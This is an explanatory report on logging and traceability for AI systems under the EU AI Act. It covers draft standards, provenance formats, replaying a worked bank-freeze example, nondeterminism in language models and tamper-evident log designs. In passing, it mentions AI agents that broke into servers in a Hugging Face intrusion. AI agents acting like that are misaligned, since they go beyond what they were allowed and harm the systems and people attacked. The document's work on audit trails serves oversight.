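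ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems in general. Its 2025 draft, published by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) as *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers what should trigger a log entry, what the entry should contain, and who may read it. EN 18229-1 is a European standard that applies this material to the AI Act. Its May 2026 draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has separate clauses for each of the Act's three purposes for logging and for remote biometric identification. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this division of labour as deliberate. The international committee writes the technical specification, and the European committee refers to it and adds an annex that matches the standard to the Act.

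The European draft defines an event as a change of state, or of a particular set of circumstances, over time. An expected change that doesn't happen also counts as an event. For example, if a recruiter skips a required review of a rejection, the missing review is an event, though the system can record it only if someone has programmed it to check for the review. The ISO draft doesn't include "event" in its list of terms, but it describes time-stamped events as recorded occurrences tied to a specific moment, such as a prediction, an error or a user's action.

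Under the ISO draft, a log entry can include the time, the source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. These fields would make a reasonable common record, but they are optional. The draft recommends timestamps without setting a fixed accuracy. Unlike a firm under the trading rules, the provider chooses an accuracy that suits the system and justifies the choice.

Neither standard was ready for companies to rely on in late 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final-draft stage in the spring, according to Smith. The German standards body DIN's page *Artificial intelligence* gives the title as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests that the international text has been published or soon will be, but the German edition it lists is still based on the final draft of the European version. CEN's catalogue forecasts that the European version will be published on 14 June 2027.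 EN 18229-1 entered its public enquiry on 28 May 2026, and its publication is forecast for 30 May 2027. These dates would leave about six months for the Commission's review and for companies to adapt before the first deadline.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) have allowed some draft AI standards to skip the final vote if they are approved at the enquiry stage. Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version. If EN 18229-1 is one of those drafts, anyone who objects to it now may not see a change until after companies have built their logging systems.

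### How a risk assessment decides what to log

Under the ISO draft, the provider must consider risk when deciding which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to log. The provider must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation, so a regulator can at least challenge them.

The European draft adds a procedure in which the provider identifies hazardous situations (circumstances that expose people to possible harm) and uses a table to find the requirements for each. For example, if the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. The provider must also keep reassessing which events to log.

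Suppose the provider of a hiring tool identifies a danger that the tool scores applicants with foreign qualifications too low. It could log the country of each qualification beside the score and look for a pattern. If nobody at the provider considers that a summary might omit relevant experience, the log need not contain the summaries, and without them nobody can later see the omission.

The log contents required by the ISO draft may not help reveal a faulty output. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the draft by the German technology association VDE, lists error codes and messages, their severity and impact, retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. These would help an engineer repair the software, but an AI-written summary that omits six years of experience produces no error code. The draft also lists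 user requests and their outcomes as triggers for logging, so a careful provider could record every ranking.

### A hiring process with three systems

In an invented example, an employer receives 400 applications for a job. A general-purpose office assistant from one vendor summarises each application, and a ranking tool from another vendor scores the summaries. An agent built by the employer's staff then sends a rejection to everyone outside the top 20. One applicant ran a warehouse for six years, but her summary leaves this out, and she is rejected after ranking 31st.

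The ranking tool is easy to classify as high-risk. Annex III includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, classifies tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk. The vendor can't avoid this classification by having a recruiter make the final decision, because the European Commission looks at the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change.

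The summariser might be exempt on its own, because Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work and don't profile people. But under the draft guidelines, several AI systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and an exemption for one part then no longer applies. The ranking tool's only information about the applicants comes from the summaries, so the summariser is covered. Preparatory work stays exempt only if it is separable and doesn't feed into the examination of an individual case.

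The same rule applies to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, such as an agent that decides which job applicants to reject. If a recruiter chose whom to reject and the agent only sent the letters, there would be a fair argument for exempting the agent, since it would no longer influence the decision. An ordinary script that did the same job might not count as an AI system, because the Act's definition covers only software that infers how to produce its output.

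| Step | Is it likely to need a log under Article 12? |
|---|---|
| Summarising applications for the ranking tool | Yes, as part of the combined system |
| Ranking the applicants | Yes |
| Choosing whom to reject | Yes |
| Sending letters to people a recruiter chose | Possibly not |
| Booking rooms for the interviews | Probably not |

Leaving out the fourth step could be a mistake. If the agent mixed up two people with the same surname and rejected the best applicant, the error would be in the sending step, and the ranking log would not show it. The test in the draft guidelines is whether a step influences a decision, which suits systems that interpret and analyse better than systems that carry out decisions.

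A "yes" also means only that the combined system must be able to log events relevant to the Act's purposes, not that it must store every summary. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's software and compliance teams, turned the Act's technical requirements for hiring systems into 488 questions for developers. One question on Article 12 is which outputs or patterns the developers treat as signs of risk. The suggested evidence includes logs of inputs and outputs, and automatic alerts when a measure of fairness between groups passes a threshold. The logs could reveal the missing warehouse job, but the alerts probably wouldn't, because omitting one woman's experience hardly changes a group average.

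### Where the chain could break between companies

Once the three systems count as one, the provider of that system is probably the employer, which may think of itself as a customer. A company takes on a provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) warns that merely using an off-the-shelf generative tool for a high-risk purpose can have this effect. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes along the chain of companies that supply and use a system.

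The office assistant's vendor would then have to give the employer technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. The vendor has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, as many vendors of general tools will want to specify. But a line in the terms of service doesn't protect a vendor that advertises the product for screening CVs, because the Commission would treat hiring as part of the intended purpose.

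If the disclaimer holds, the vendor isn't the provider of a high-risk system, so it has no duty under Article 19 to keep its logs. Those logs may be the only record of the model version and the exact instructions that produced the faulty summary. The employer must keep the logs under its own control, but these will include the summary only if the employer's software saved a copy when the summary arrived.

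Contracts could close part of this gap. The amended Act requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply, and adds fines for breaking this rule. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. Punzi and colleagues doubt that the law helps smaller companies enough, because the makers of general-purpose models have more bargaining power and can withhold trade secrets. The Act also entitles companies that build on these models to only part of the documentation that regulators can obtain.

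Even if all three logs survive, someone has to match them. Article 12 doesn't require a shared identifier for the applicant or the run. The ISO draft requires links between events only where they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. The employer could give each application a number that both vendors record, similar to the trading venues' shared codes, but it would have to set this up before the first complaint.

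### The case for flexible content, and its limits

The most obvious criticism of Article 12 is that it requires so few fields. The defence is that high-risk systems have very little in common. A program that controls a city's water supply and one that marks exams need different fields, whereas share trades are similar enough for one list of fields to cover them. Logging also costs money and can slow a system down, as the ISO draft's introduction acknowledges. According to the same introduction, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running.

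That last argument supports flexibility, but it also supports a fixed minimum. If developers can't predict which events will matter, a log limited to the risks they predicted will sometimes omit the cause of the harm. Reassessing the choice later helps the next applicant but can't restore the misleading summary that the ranking tool used for this one. Risk assessment seems the right way to choose most of the content, but it's a weaker reason for leaving the time, the system's version and a shared identifier optional, since nearly every investigation needs them. The rules on biometric identification show that legislators could write a short list of required contents.

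A related weakness is that the log is meant for authorities and providers. The European draft interprets traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough for either of them to verify that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. The hiring system could pass this test with no record of the warehouse job, because it was the right version and it ranked applicants as intended. Yet the rejected woman has a separate right under Article 86 to an explanation from the employer, and the employer will find it hard to give an accurate one without the summary.

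Article 12 also doesn't explicitly require that altered or deleted log entries be detectable. The draft standards partly make up for this. The ISO draft requires organisations to identify what they need to protect the integrity of their logs, and the European draft has a subclause on log protection. But a company might read the ISO wording as satisfied by access controls, which keep outsiders out but don't stop the company's own administrator from editing an entry. Flexibility is a weak reason for not requiring detection, because hash chains and digital signatures, which make such edits detectable, work the same way whatever the entry contains.

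The six-month minimum is short compared with the five years for which trading venues keep order records, or with California's rule that police keep an AI draft for as long as they keep the report. The lawsuit over Gene Lokken's care began the year after his injury. By then, a log kept for only six months after the insurer stopped paying could already have been deleted. A rejected job applicant may also need months to suspect that software was involved. If she turns to a public equality body, the amended Act lets that body get the records through the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act and may then have to request them from the employer.

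Six months is the minimum, and a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" should probably be longer for hiring. But the companies make that judgment first, and a provider that doesn't regard a lost job as irreversible harm avoids the European draft's longer period. Keeping everything for years is also a problem, because the log may contain the CVs of hundreds of people who were never hired, and data protection law limits how long an employer can hold them.

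A cheaper remedy would be to suspend deletion of an applicant's records as soon as she complains. The amended Act similarly lets the EU's AI Office order a company to retain data needed to check compliance, but only for systems that the Office supervises directly. These are mainly systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The power would not normally cover a ranking tool that an independent vendor built on another company's model.

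## A common record for all three roles, worked through on one example

Most companies will have to choose their own log fields under Article 12, but they can build on existing work. W3C PROV is a general standard for provenance, PROV-AGENT extends it to AI agents, and OpenTelemetry's conventions cover calls to language models and tools. Each has a gap that would prevent an investigator from tracing the frozen bank account all the way back to the customer's message. The gaps are in different places, so a common record can combine parts of all three.

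### PROV: what came from what

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), the standard's data model, has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a message, a file or a score. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent. A person, a company or any running program can be an agent in PROV, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

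Seven core relations connect them. The right-hand column applies each one to the invented bank.

| Relation | From | To | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| used | Activity | Entity | The scoring run took the summary as input |
| wasGeneratedBy | Entity | Activity | The summary came out of the summarising run |
| wasInformedBy | Activity | Activity | The scoring run used something the summarising run produced |
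| wasDerivedFrom | Entity | Entity | The summary is a transformation of the message |
| wasAttributedTo | Entity | Agent | The summary is the vendor's product |
| wasAssociatedWith | Activity | Agent | The account agent carried out the freeze |
| actedOnBehalfOf | Agent | Agent | The account agent acted for the fraud manager |

The first relation shows that the fraud model used the summary, which the bank's plain trace left open, but not whether the summary made any difference. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas. The painting session used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. Derivation requires a chain of use and generation, but such a chain is therefore not sufficient, and whoever writes the PROV record must decide whether one thing derives from another. According to the documentation of prov, a software library for the standard,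 a PROV record is someone's account of what happened, and two conflicting accounts can both be valid PROV. The bank and its software vendor could therefore each file a valid record that contradicts the other's.

PROV has been a stable W3C recommendation since April 2013. It is designed for use with any subject matter, so it has no type for a prompt, a score or a threshold, but anyone can add subtypes for them.

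A gap that is harder to fill is that PROV has no relation for whether one text supports or contradicts another. If a summary drops the word "not" from a customer's message, PROV can record that the summary derives from the message, but not that it contradicts it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates what influenced an agent's output from the evidence that supports it. A false item in an agent's memory, for instance, can cause an action while supporting nothing. The survey adds relations for support and contradiction, but logging software can't fill them in by watching data move, so a person or another model has to compare the two texts.

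### PROV-AGENT: model calls in the same graph

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV standard for use in scientific computing. Some agent software already logged prompts and responses, but usually separately from the rest of the workflow, so a scientist who found a bad answer could not trace what it had affected. PROV-AGENT defines AI agents as a subtype of PROV's agent, tool runs and model calls as subtypes of activity, and prompts and responses as subtypes of entity. A separate record holds the model's name, provider and settings. When a tool relies on a model's answer, a *wasInformedBy* relation connects the tool run to the model call.

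The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts how different settings would affect the layers above, and a scoring routine rates the options. An agent then uses a language model, GPT-4o, to choose one. Each choice affects the next, so one wrong answer can cause errors further up the part. With everything recorded in one graph, a user can find the data behind a decision, its effect on the workflow, the later outputs it influenced, and the point at which bad data entered. The bank's investigator would need much the same searches.

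Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The software is open source. Its first version supports only language models, and the only details it records about an agent are an identifier and a name, although the design allows for more in both cases. The printer's scores appear in the graph as ordinary data, as the bank's fraud score would. The design has no class for a threshold or an approval.

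### OpenTelemetry: what called what

In OpenTelemetry, the record of one operation is a *span*, and a trace is a tree of spans. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, points out that ordinary tracing had spans for web requests and database queries but none for invoking an agent. The generative AI conventions add spans for model calls, document searches, tool calls and the creation and invocation of agents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation it belongs to. Separate fields record the model that the caller requested and the model that produced the response. The investigator needs the second name because a request for "gpt-4" might get a reply from "gpt-4-0613".

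The parent link doesn't always show which outputs a step used. If one control program at the bank calls the summariser, then the fraud model, then the freezing tool, all three spans can have that program as their parent, and nothing in the tree shows that the fraud model used the summary to compute its score. PROV's *used* relation would show this.

The fraud score fits badly because the list of standard operations includes chat and document retrieval but not scoring by a statistical model. The bank could log the scoring as a tool call, but then the score would go into the result field, which is off by default. A tool call also has no field for the permission that allowed it.

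If the bank stores prompts and answers outside the trace, it could sample its traces and still save every summary. OpenTelemetry recommends that logging software run the routine that saves this text whether or not sampling keeps the span. But if sampling discards the span, it also discards the reference to the saved text, so the bank should also file the text under the customer's case number.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still unfinished. Its *Generative AI semantic conventions* is now only a notice that they have moved to their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and found no official release there by 21 August. Existing logging tools are supposed to keep using the older version until the user opts in to the new one, so two systems can both follow the conventions and still name the same field differently.

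### Common fields and role-specific fields

The table below lists fields that an investigator needs for any step, whatever its role, and where the two general formats put them.

| Common field | PROV | OpenTelemetry's AI conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier of the event and of the run | Identifier for each activity | Span and trace identifiers |
| Event that came before | wasInformedBy, if data passed between them | Parent span |
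| Start and end time | Yes | Yes |
| System and exact version | Agent, with the version as an added attribute | Model name, agent name and version |
| Person or organisation responsible | wasAssociatedWith, actedOnBehalfOf | No field for a person |
| Inputs | used | Opt-in |
| Output | wasGeneratedBy | Opt-in |
| Case number shared between companies | Added attribute | Conversation identifier, if all of them use it |
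| Success or error | Added attribute | Error type |

The remaining fields come from the disputes over Draft One and nH Predict and from the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Role | Further fields | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive | Source passage behind each statement; passages that no statement reflects; notes a person gave the model; first output; each edit and its author | Draft One |
| Analytic | Input values with their dates; score and uncertainty; threshold or target in force; explanation shown, and to whom; human decision and reason | nH Predict |
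| Execution | Authority and its limits; tool and exact arguments; result; side effects; attempt number and resets; messages between agents | OpenAI's agents |

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of an international meeting on AI safety in May with more than 100 contributors. For comparison, its companion report on AI agents recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The traces should cover how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

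This list goes well beyond OpenTelemetry's defaults. Most of it matches the execution row, but it adds reasoning. The case of the OpenAI agent that stayed out of the attack shows that rejected plans would be worth keeping. Influence, however, can't be observed directly. A log can record that a document was in the prompt, but the model's account of why the document mattered may be wrong. The list omits the threshold behind a score and the source passage behind a statement. That is understandable in guidance for agents, but the bank's agent acted on both a score and a statement.

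The Consensus makes the operator of the coordinating software responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent when several agents work together. This rule suits the bank, which calls all three systems itself, but it would not have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face, because no one coordinated the agents with the servers they broke into.

### The frozen account, record by record

This invented example uses the bank from the opening section, but with a smaller mistake. The customer writes: "I'm abroad and will pay a €2,400 deposit to a new landlord on Friday. I have not shared my login with him." The summariser turns this into: "Customer is abroad, will pay a €2,400 deposit to a new landlord on Friday, and has shared her login with him." The fraud model returns a score of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank's threshold is 0.80, so the agent freezes the account.

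These are the three linked records:

| Field | Summary | Score | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | E1 | E2 | E3 |
| Run and case | T501, case 88 | T501, case 88 | T501, case 88 |
| Event that came before | Arrival of message M1 | E1 | E2 |
| Time (UTC) | 09:14:02 | 09:14:05 | 09:14:06 |
| System and version | Summariser 4.2 | Fraud model 11 | Account agent 2.0 |
| Responsible | Software vendor | Fraud-detection firm | Bank's fraud manager |
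| Inputs | Message M1 | Summary S1, transactions X1 | Score D1 |
| Output | Summary S1 | Score D1 | Freeze F1 |
| Status | Success | Success | Success |
| Role-specific fields | Last clause of S1 comes from the second sentence of M1 | Score 0.83, threshold 0.80, no human decision | Rule 7 allows a freeze without approval at 0.80 or above; tool "freeze account"; account 2291; all outgoing payments blocked |

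The customer complains the following week. The investigator searches for account 2291 and finds E3. The agent froze the right account, and Rule 7 covered the action, so the freeze complied with the bank's rules. E3's input is the score D1, which came from E2.

In E2, the score is 0.03 above the threshold. The fraud model used two inputs, the transactions, which match the bank's ledger, and the summary. The summary contains a statement that would worry any fraud team, that the customer had given a stranger her login. The investigator therefore goes back to E1 and follows the link from that statement to the customer's own sentence, which contains a "not" that the summary left out.

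Using the common fields, the investigator traced the freeze to the message. The discovery also required the stored texts and the link between statement and source, and someone still had to read both sentences. With OpenTelemetry's defaults, the investigator could have followed the trail only as far as E1.

### What a corrected replay proves

The investigator now runs the scoring step again. The first run changes nothing, to check that the stored model still returns 0.83. The second restores the missing word and keeps everything else the same:

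$$f(S_1, X_1) = 0.83 \qquad f(S_1', X_1) = 0.41$$

Here *f* is version 11 of the fraud model, $X_1$ the stored transactions, $S_1$ the original summary and $S_1'$ the corrected one. Since 0.41 is far below 0.80, Rule 7 would not have allowed the freeze. For this customer, model and threshold, losing the word raised the score enough to trigger a freeze.

That is strong evidence only if the correction is minimal. If the investigator had written a new and friendlier summary, the drop could have come from any of the changes.

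Nor was the lost word the only cause. Suppose the investigator also replaces the new landlord in the transactions with someone the customer has paid for years:

| | New recipient | Familiar recipient |
|---|---|---|
| "has shared her login" | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| "has not shared her login" | 0.41 | 0.22 |

Either change alone would have prevented the freeze, so replay shows that the outcome depended on both inputs. Deciding which of them was a fault takes a standard from outside the model. The bank blames the summary because it was wrong, while paying a new landlord is ordinary.

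A single replay can also make a real error look harmless. If the summary had contained two false statements, each alarming enough on its own to push the score above 0.80, correcting either one would leave the score above the threshold. An investigator who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Correcting them together as well as separately avoids this mistake, but the number of replays grows quickly, since ten suspect statements have 1,023 possible combinations of corrections.

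The replay doesn't explain why the summariser dropped the word. The low score also doesn't prove that the customer was safe, since the fraud model may be poor. If the bank has another rule that freezes accounts after a foreign login, that rule might have frozen the account anyway, so the investigator should run the later steps too.

### What a replay needs

The bank could test the score only because it had kept four kinds of material.

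- **Inputs.** The fraud model needs the transactions as they stood at 09:14:05. Today's history includes the freeze and would give a different score.
- **Versions.** These cover the model, the instructions around it, the code that prepares its inputs, and the threshold. If a vendor has retired the model, the bank can't replay the step at all.
- **Settings.** For a language model these include the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and the *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices.
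- **Tool results.** An agent that replays its run must receive the answers its tools gave at the time, and the freezing tool must be a dummy, or the replay will freeze the account again.

Stored tool results are also limited, because they cover only the requests the agent made in the original run. With the corrected summary, the agent might look up the landlord's address, which it did not do the first time, so there is no stored answer. The investigator then has to query the live system, which may have changed, or invent a plausible reply, and the replay is partly a simulation from that point on.

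### Why identical settings can give different outputs

The fraud model in this example is a conventional statistical model, so the same inputs and software should return 0.83 every time. The summariser is a language model and may give different outputs for the same input. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable one, which in principle removes all chance from the result.

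A language model does a vast number of additions, and computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

The order can change because a server handles several customers' requests together, as a *batch*. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that each calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, while the answer to one request still varies with the size of its batch. The bank's investigator can't recreate the traffic on the vendor's server at 09:14:02.

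Most of the time the differences are too small to change which token is chosen. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares runs under 12 combinations of hardware and settings. Until two runs diverge, they choose the same tokens with slightly different probabilities. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the model then generates every later token from different preceding text.

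Engineers can remove this effect, but doing so reduces throughput. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). A small open model, Qwen3-8B, then gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, with a throughput penalty of about 61.5 percent. Another project, LLM-42, enforces repeatability only for selected requests, so the overhead grows with the share of traffic that needs repeatability. A bank could use that for messages that might lead to a freeze. It would have to do so from the start, because a repeatable rerun can't recover the conditions of an original run that wasn't repeatable.

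When the temperature is above zero, small shifts in probability also change how often the model picks each word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures these shifts across several models, batch sizes and types of processor, including Nvidia's A100 and H200. They were negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Batch effects would therefore be a poor explanation for the summariser dropping "not" if it had given the word a probability of 0.99, but a reasonable one if the probability was 0.5. A log that kept the probabilities would let the investigator distinguish these cases.

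Commercial services also change in ways the customer can't see. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and it returns a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice changes on its side. Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same result either, since OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) therefore advises researchers to archive the raw outputs as well as fixing the seed. Investigators have even more reason to archive them.

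Rerunning the summariser once proves little either way. Suppose the investigator runs it 100 times on the customer's message and it drops the "not" three times. The true rate is then probably between 1 and 8 percent, which is a serious defect in a product that summarises thousands of messages a day. Even if it never drops the word, the vendor can't rule out its model as the source of the error, because a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs would fail to appear in 100 runs about nine times out of ten. The investigator needs the stored summary to prove that the summariser dropped the word in this case.

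### One schema, or evidence for each task and reader?

The best argument for a single schema is that it makes it easier to find other cases once the investigator has found the lost word. The bank now wants to find every account frozen since version 4.2 of the summariser went live. If all three systems use the same field names, it can do this with one search, just as a European regulator can use an algorithm's identifier to find all of its trades. Otherwise, someone has to write and maintain a translation for each vendor's format. Tallam goes further and proposes a single evidence record that ties each decision about an agent's action to what the network, identity, device and data controls then did. Usually, these controls make separate decisions, each based on only part of the context.

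Critics reply that matching fields can have different meanings. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, that "structural uniformity does not guarantee semantic equivalence". Suppose that two fraud firms both report a score of 0.83. One means an 83 percent chance of fraud, while the other means that the account looks riskier than 83 percent of accounts, which is true of about one account in six. A search for scores above 0.80 would return both kinds of score, and the shared format would make the mistake harder to notice.

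Another approach starts with who will read the record. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that developers, operators, auditors, users and affected outsiders need different evidence about the same action. The bank's engineers need the full trace. The customer needs to know what the bank did, under what authority, who is responsible and how to get it corrected. The full trace might expose other people's data to her, and a short summary might omit the sentence she needs to contest.

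Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces. Only six clearly showed where a check could stop the agent, two how to recover from a wrong action, and one how someone could challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo picked documents rich in technical detail, so these counts don't measure how common such controls are in practice. But they do suggest that a schema based on what developers already publish would not serve the customer.

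The user's task matters as well. Taufer, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data*, object that OpenTelemetry's conventions omit what the user was doing before a request and what they did with the answer. In a programming course with 35 students and four assignments, 37 of the 140 student-assignment pairs had no recorded use of the AI assistant. Those students might have been doing well alone or stuck without asking for help, and only the record of their own code could show which. The paper's format therefore includes the user's situation and assessment alongside the prompt and response. The record is similarly ambiguous when a fraud clerk reads a summary and does nothing.

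A common core with role-specific extensions meets the first demand. Tracing E3 back to the message used only common fields, as would most of the search for other affected accounts. The design also meets much of the second demand. Shi and DiFranzo themselves suggest a separate view for each reader, all tied to the same action identifier and source record. The customer could then have a four-line view of E3 even if the auditor's view ran to forty pages.

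But a view can only show what somebody recorded, and none of the role-specific fields in the table above covers whether the bank told the customer about the freeze, who could reverse it, or how she could appeal. Those facts concern what follows a decision, whichever system made it, so they need their own extension. A search of the bank's internal policies also needs its own fields. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposal by an independent researcher, includes the version of each document in the minimum evidence for such a search, because an assistant may rely on a policy that the company has since replaced. OpenTelemetry's optional list of retrieved documents requires only an identifier and a relevance score for each.

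Defining each extension's values as well as its field names would solve the problem of meaning. A score would need a statement of what it measures, and the threshold would have to use the same scale.

The main danger is that companies will treat the extensions as optional, as OpenTelemetry does with the text of prompts and answers. The bank could then produce three fully linked records that omit the summary, the threshold and the rule. A better requirement would make the relevant extension compulsory whenever a step feeds into a decision about a person, and both extensions compulsory where a step plays two roles. Experiments on what investigators can recover from different logs could show which fields should be compulsory.

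## Making altered or missing records detectable

The bank's investigator found the lost "not" by following three linked records, so the finding is only as reliable as those records. A shared format doesn't protect them, because an administrator can edit entries in any format. Cryptography can make later edits detectable, and it works the same way for a summary, a score or a payment because it treats each one as a string of bytes. Missing entries are harder to detect, because someone has to know which entries should exist, and that depends on what the system does.

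### Hash chains

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. Even a one-letter change to the input gives a completely different hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

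Here $H$ is the hash function, $e_i$ is entry number $i$, and $h_i$ is its hash.

Suppose a bank logs four customers' fraud scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and its rules allow an account freeze only at 80 or above. The agent froze the second customer's account even though she scored 78. After she complains, an employee changes the logged 78 to 83. Let $H$ be a toy hash function that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds 11 times the score and keeps the last three digits, with an initial hash of 0.

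| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Score after the edit | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 132 | 12 | 132 |
| 2 | 78 | 742 | 83 | 797 |
| 3 | 40 | 894 | 40 | 929 |
| 4 | 7 | 155 | 7 | 450 |

If the employee changes only the score, anyone who checks entry 2 computes 797 but finds 742 in the log. If the employee replaces the 742 as well, entry 3 no longer matches, because its stored hash of 894 was computed from 742. To hide the edit, the employee has to recompute every later hash, which changes the last hash in the log from 155 to 450. Anyone who wrote down the 155 can detect the edit, but if nobody did, the rebuilt chain passes every check.

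The chain also exposes entries that someone has reordered, inserted, or deleted from the middle. Toraman (2026) points out in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* that it does not expose deletions from the end. If someone deletes entry 4, the remaining three entries still form a valid chain.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) applies hash chains to a machine that an attacker might take over, such as an electronic wallet. It adds a secret key that the machine shares with a trusted computer and uses to authenticate each entry. After every entry, the machine replaces the key with the key's own hash and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over at noon finds only the noon key and can't compute the earlier keys from it, so he can't forge a morning entry. He can delete morning entries, but the trusted computer will detect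 the deletion when the two machines next connect.

Nothing can protect the entries written after noon, because the machine then writes whatever the intruder wants. The scheme also assumes that the trusted computer is trustworthy. If the bank runs both machines, it has the first key and can derive all the others.

### Signatures

Anyone can compute a hash, so a stranger who knows the bank's format could invent a whole chain that passes verification. The bank can prevent this with a *digital signature*, which it makes using a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is the bank's and that the signed data has not changed.

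The reader has to get the public key from a reliable source. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed protocol for AI decision records, gives a record its lowest rating, "Core", if its format is valid and its hash is consistent. A record is rated "Authenticated" if its signature matches a key that the reader has already accepted from another source. A key supplied inside the record doesn't count, because a forger could supply one too.

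Signing each entry separately doesn't protect the log as a whole, because if its owner deletes one record, the signatures on the others remain valid. Mih (2026) notes in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* that a reader of such a log can't tell whether it is complete or its owner has pruned it. The usual solution is to chain the entries by hash and sign the latest hash, which covers everything before it.

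### Merkle trees

Checking one entry against the latest hash of a chain is slow, because the reader has to work through every entry in between. A *Merkle tree* makes this much faster by hashing each entry, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains.

To prove that the second customer's score is in the log of four entries, the bank gives her the hash of entry 1 and the joint hash of entries 3 and 4. She hashes her own entry, combines the result with those two hashes, and compares the outcome with the published root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of about a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

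The customer doesn't receive the other customers' entries, but their hashes may reveal what the entries contain. Abak warns that a hash does not hide content that is easy to guess. If an entry contains only a score, there are 101 possibilities, and she could hash each one until the result matched the first customer's hash. Adding a random value to every entry before hashing it would prevent this.

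In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach compared a hash chain with their hash tree on a log of 80 million events. The chain might need 800 MB to prove that a randomly chosen event was present, while the tree needed 3 KB. To catch a log owner who signs conflicting versions of the log at different times, the tree can also prove that a newer root contains every entry under an older root, unchanged and in the same order. For a million entries, that proof takes at most 21 hashes under the similar scheme that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*.

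Certificate Transparency is the best-known use of such trees. Its public logs list the certificates that browsers use to identify websites, so a site's owner can spot one that nobody there requested. But Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest log operator could show different people different versions of the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the owner of any such log knows that nobody will check a particular root, the owner can tamper undetected with the entries that only that root protects.

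### An outside witness

A *witness* is an independent party that stores the latest root or hash, like the person who wrote down 155. In Mih's design, the owner keeps the log private and periodically sends the witness a signed *checkpoint*, which contains the number of entries and a hash-based commitment to all of them. The witness confirms a new checkpoint only if it extends the last one the witness itself accepted. The witness needs its own record because an owner who keeps two versions of the log can make each one consistent with that version's earlier checkpoints.

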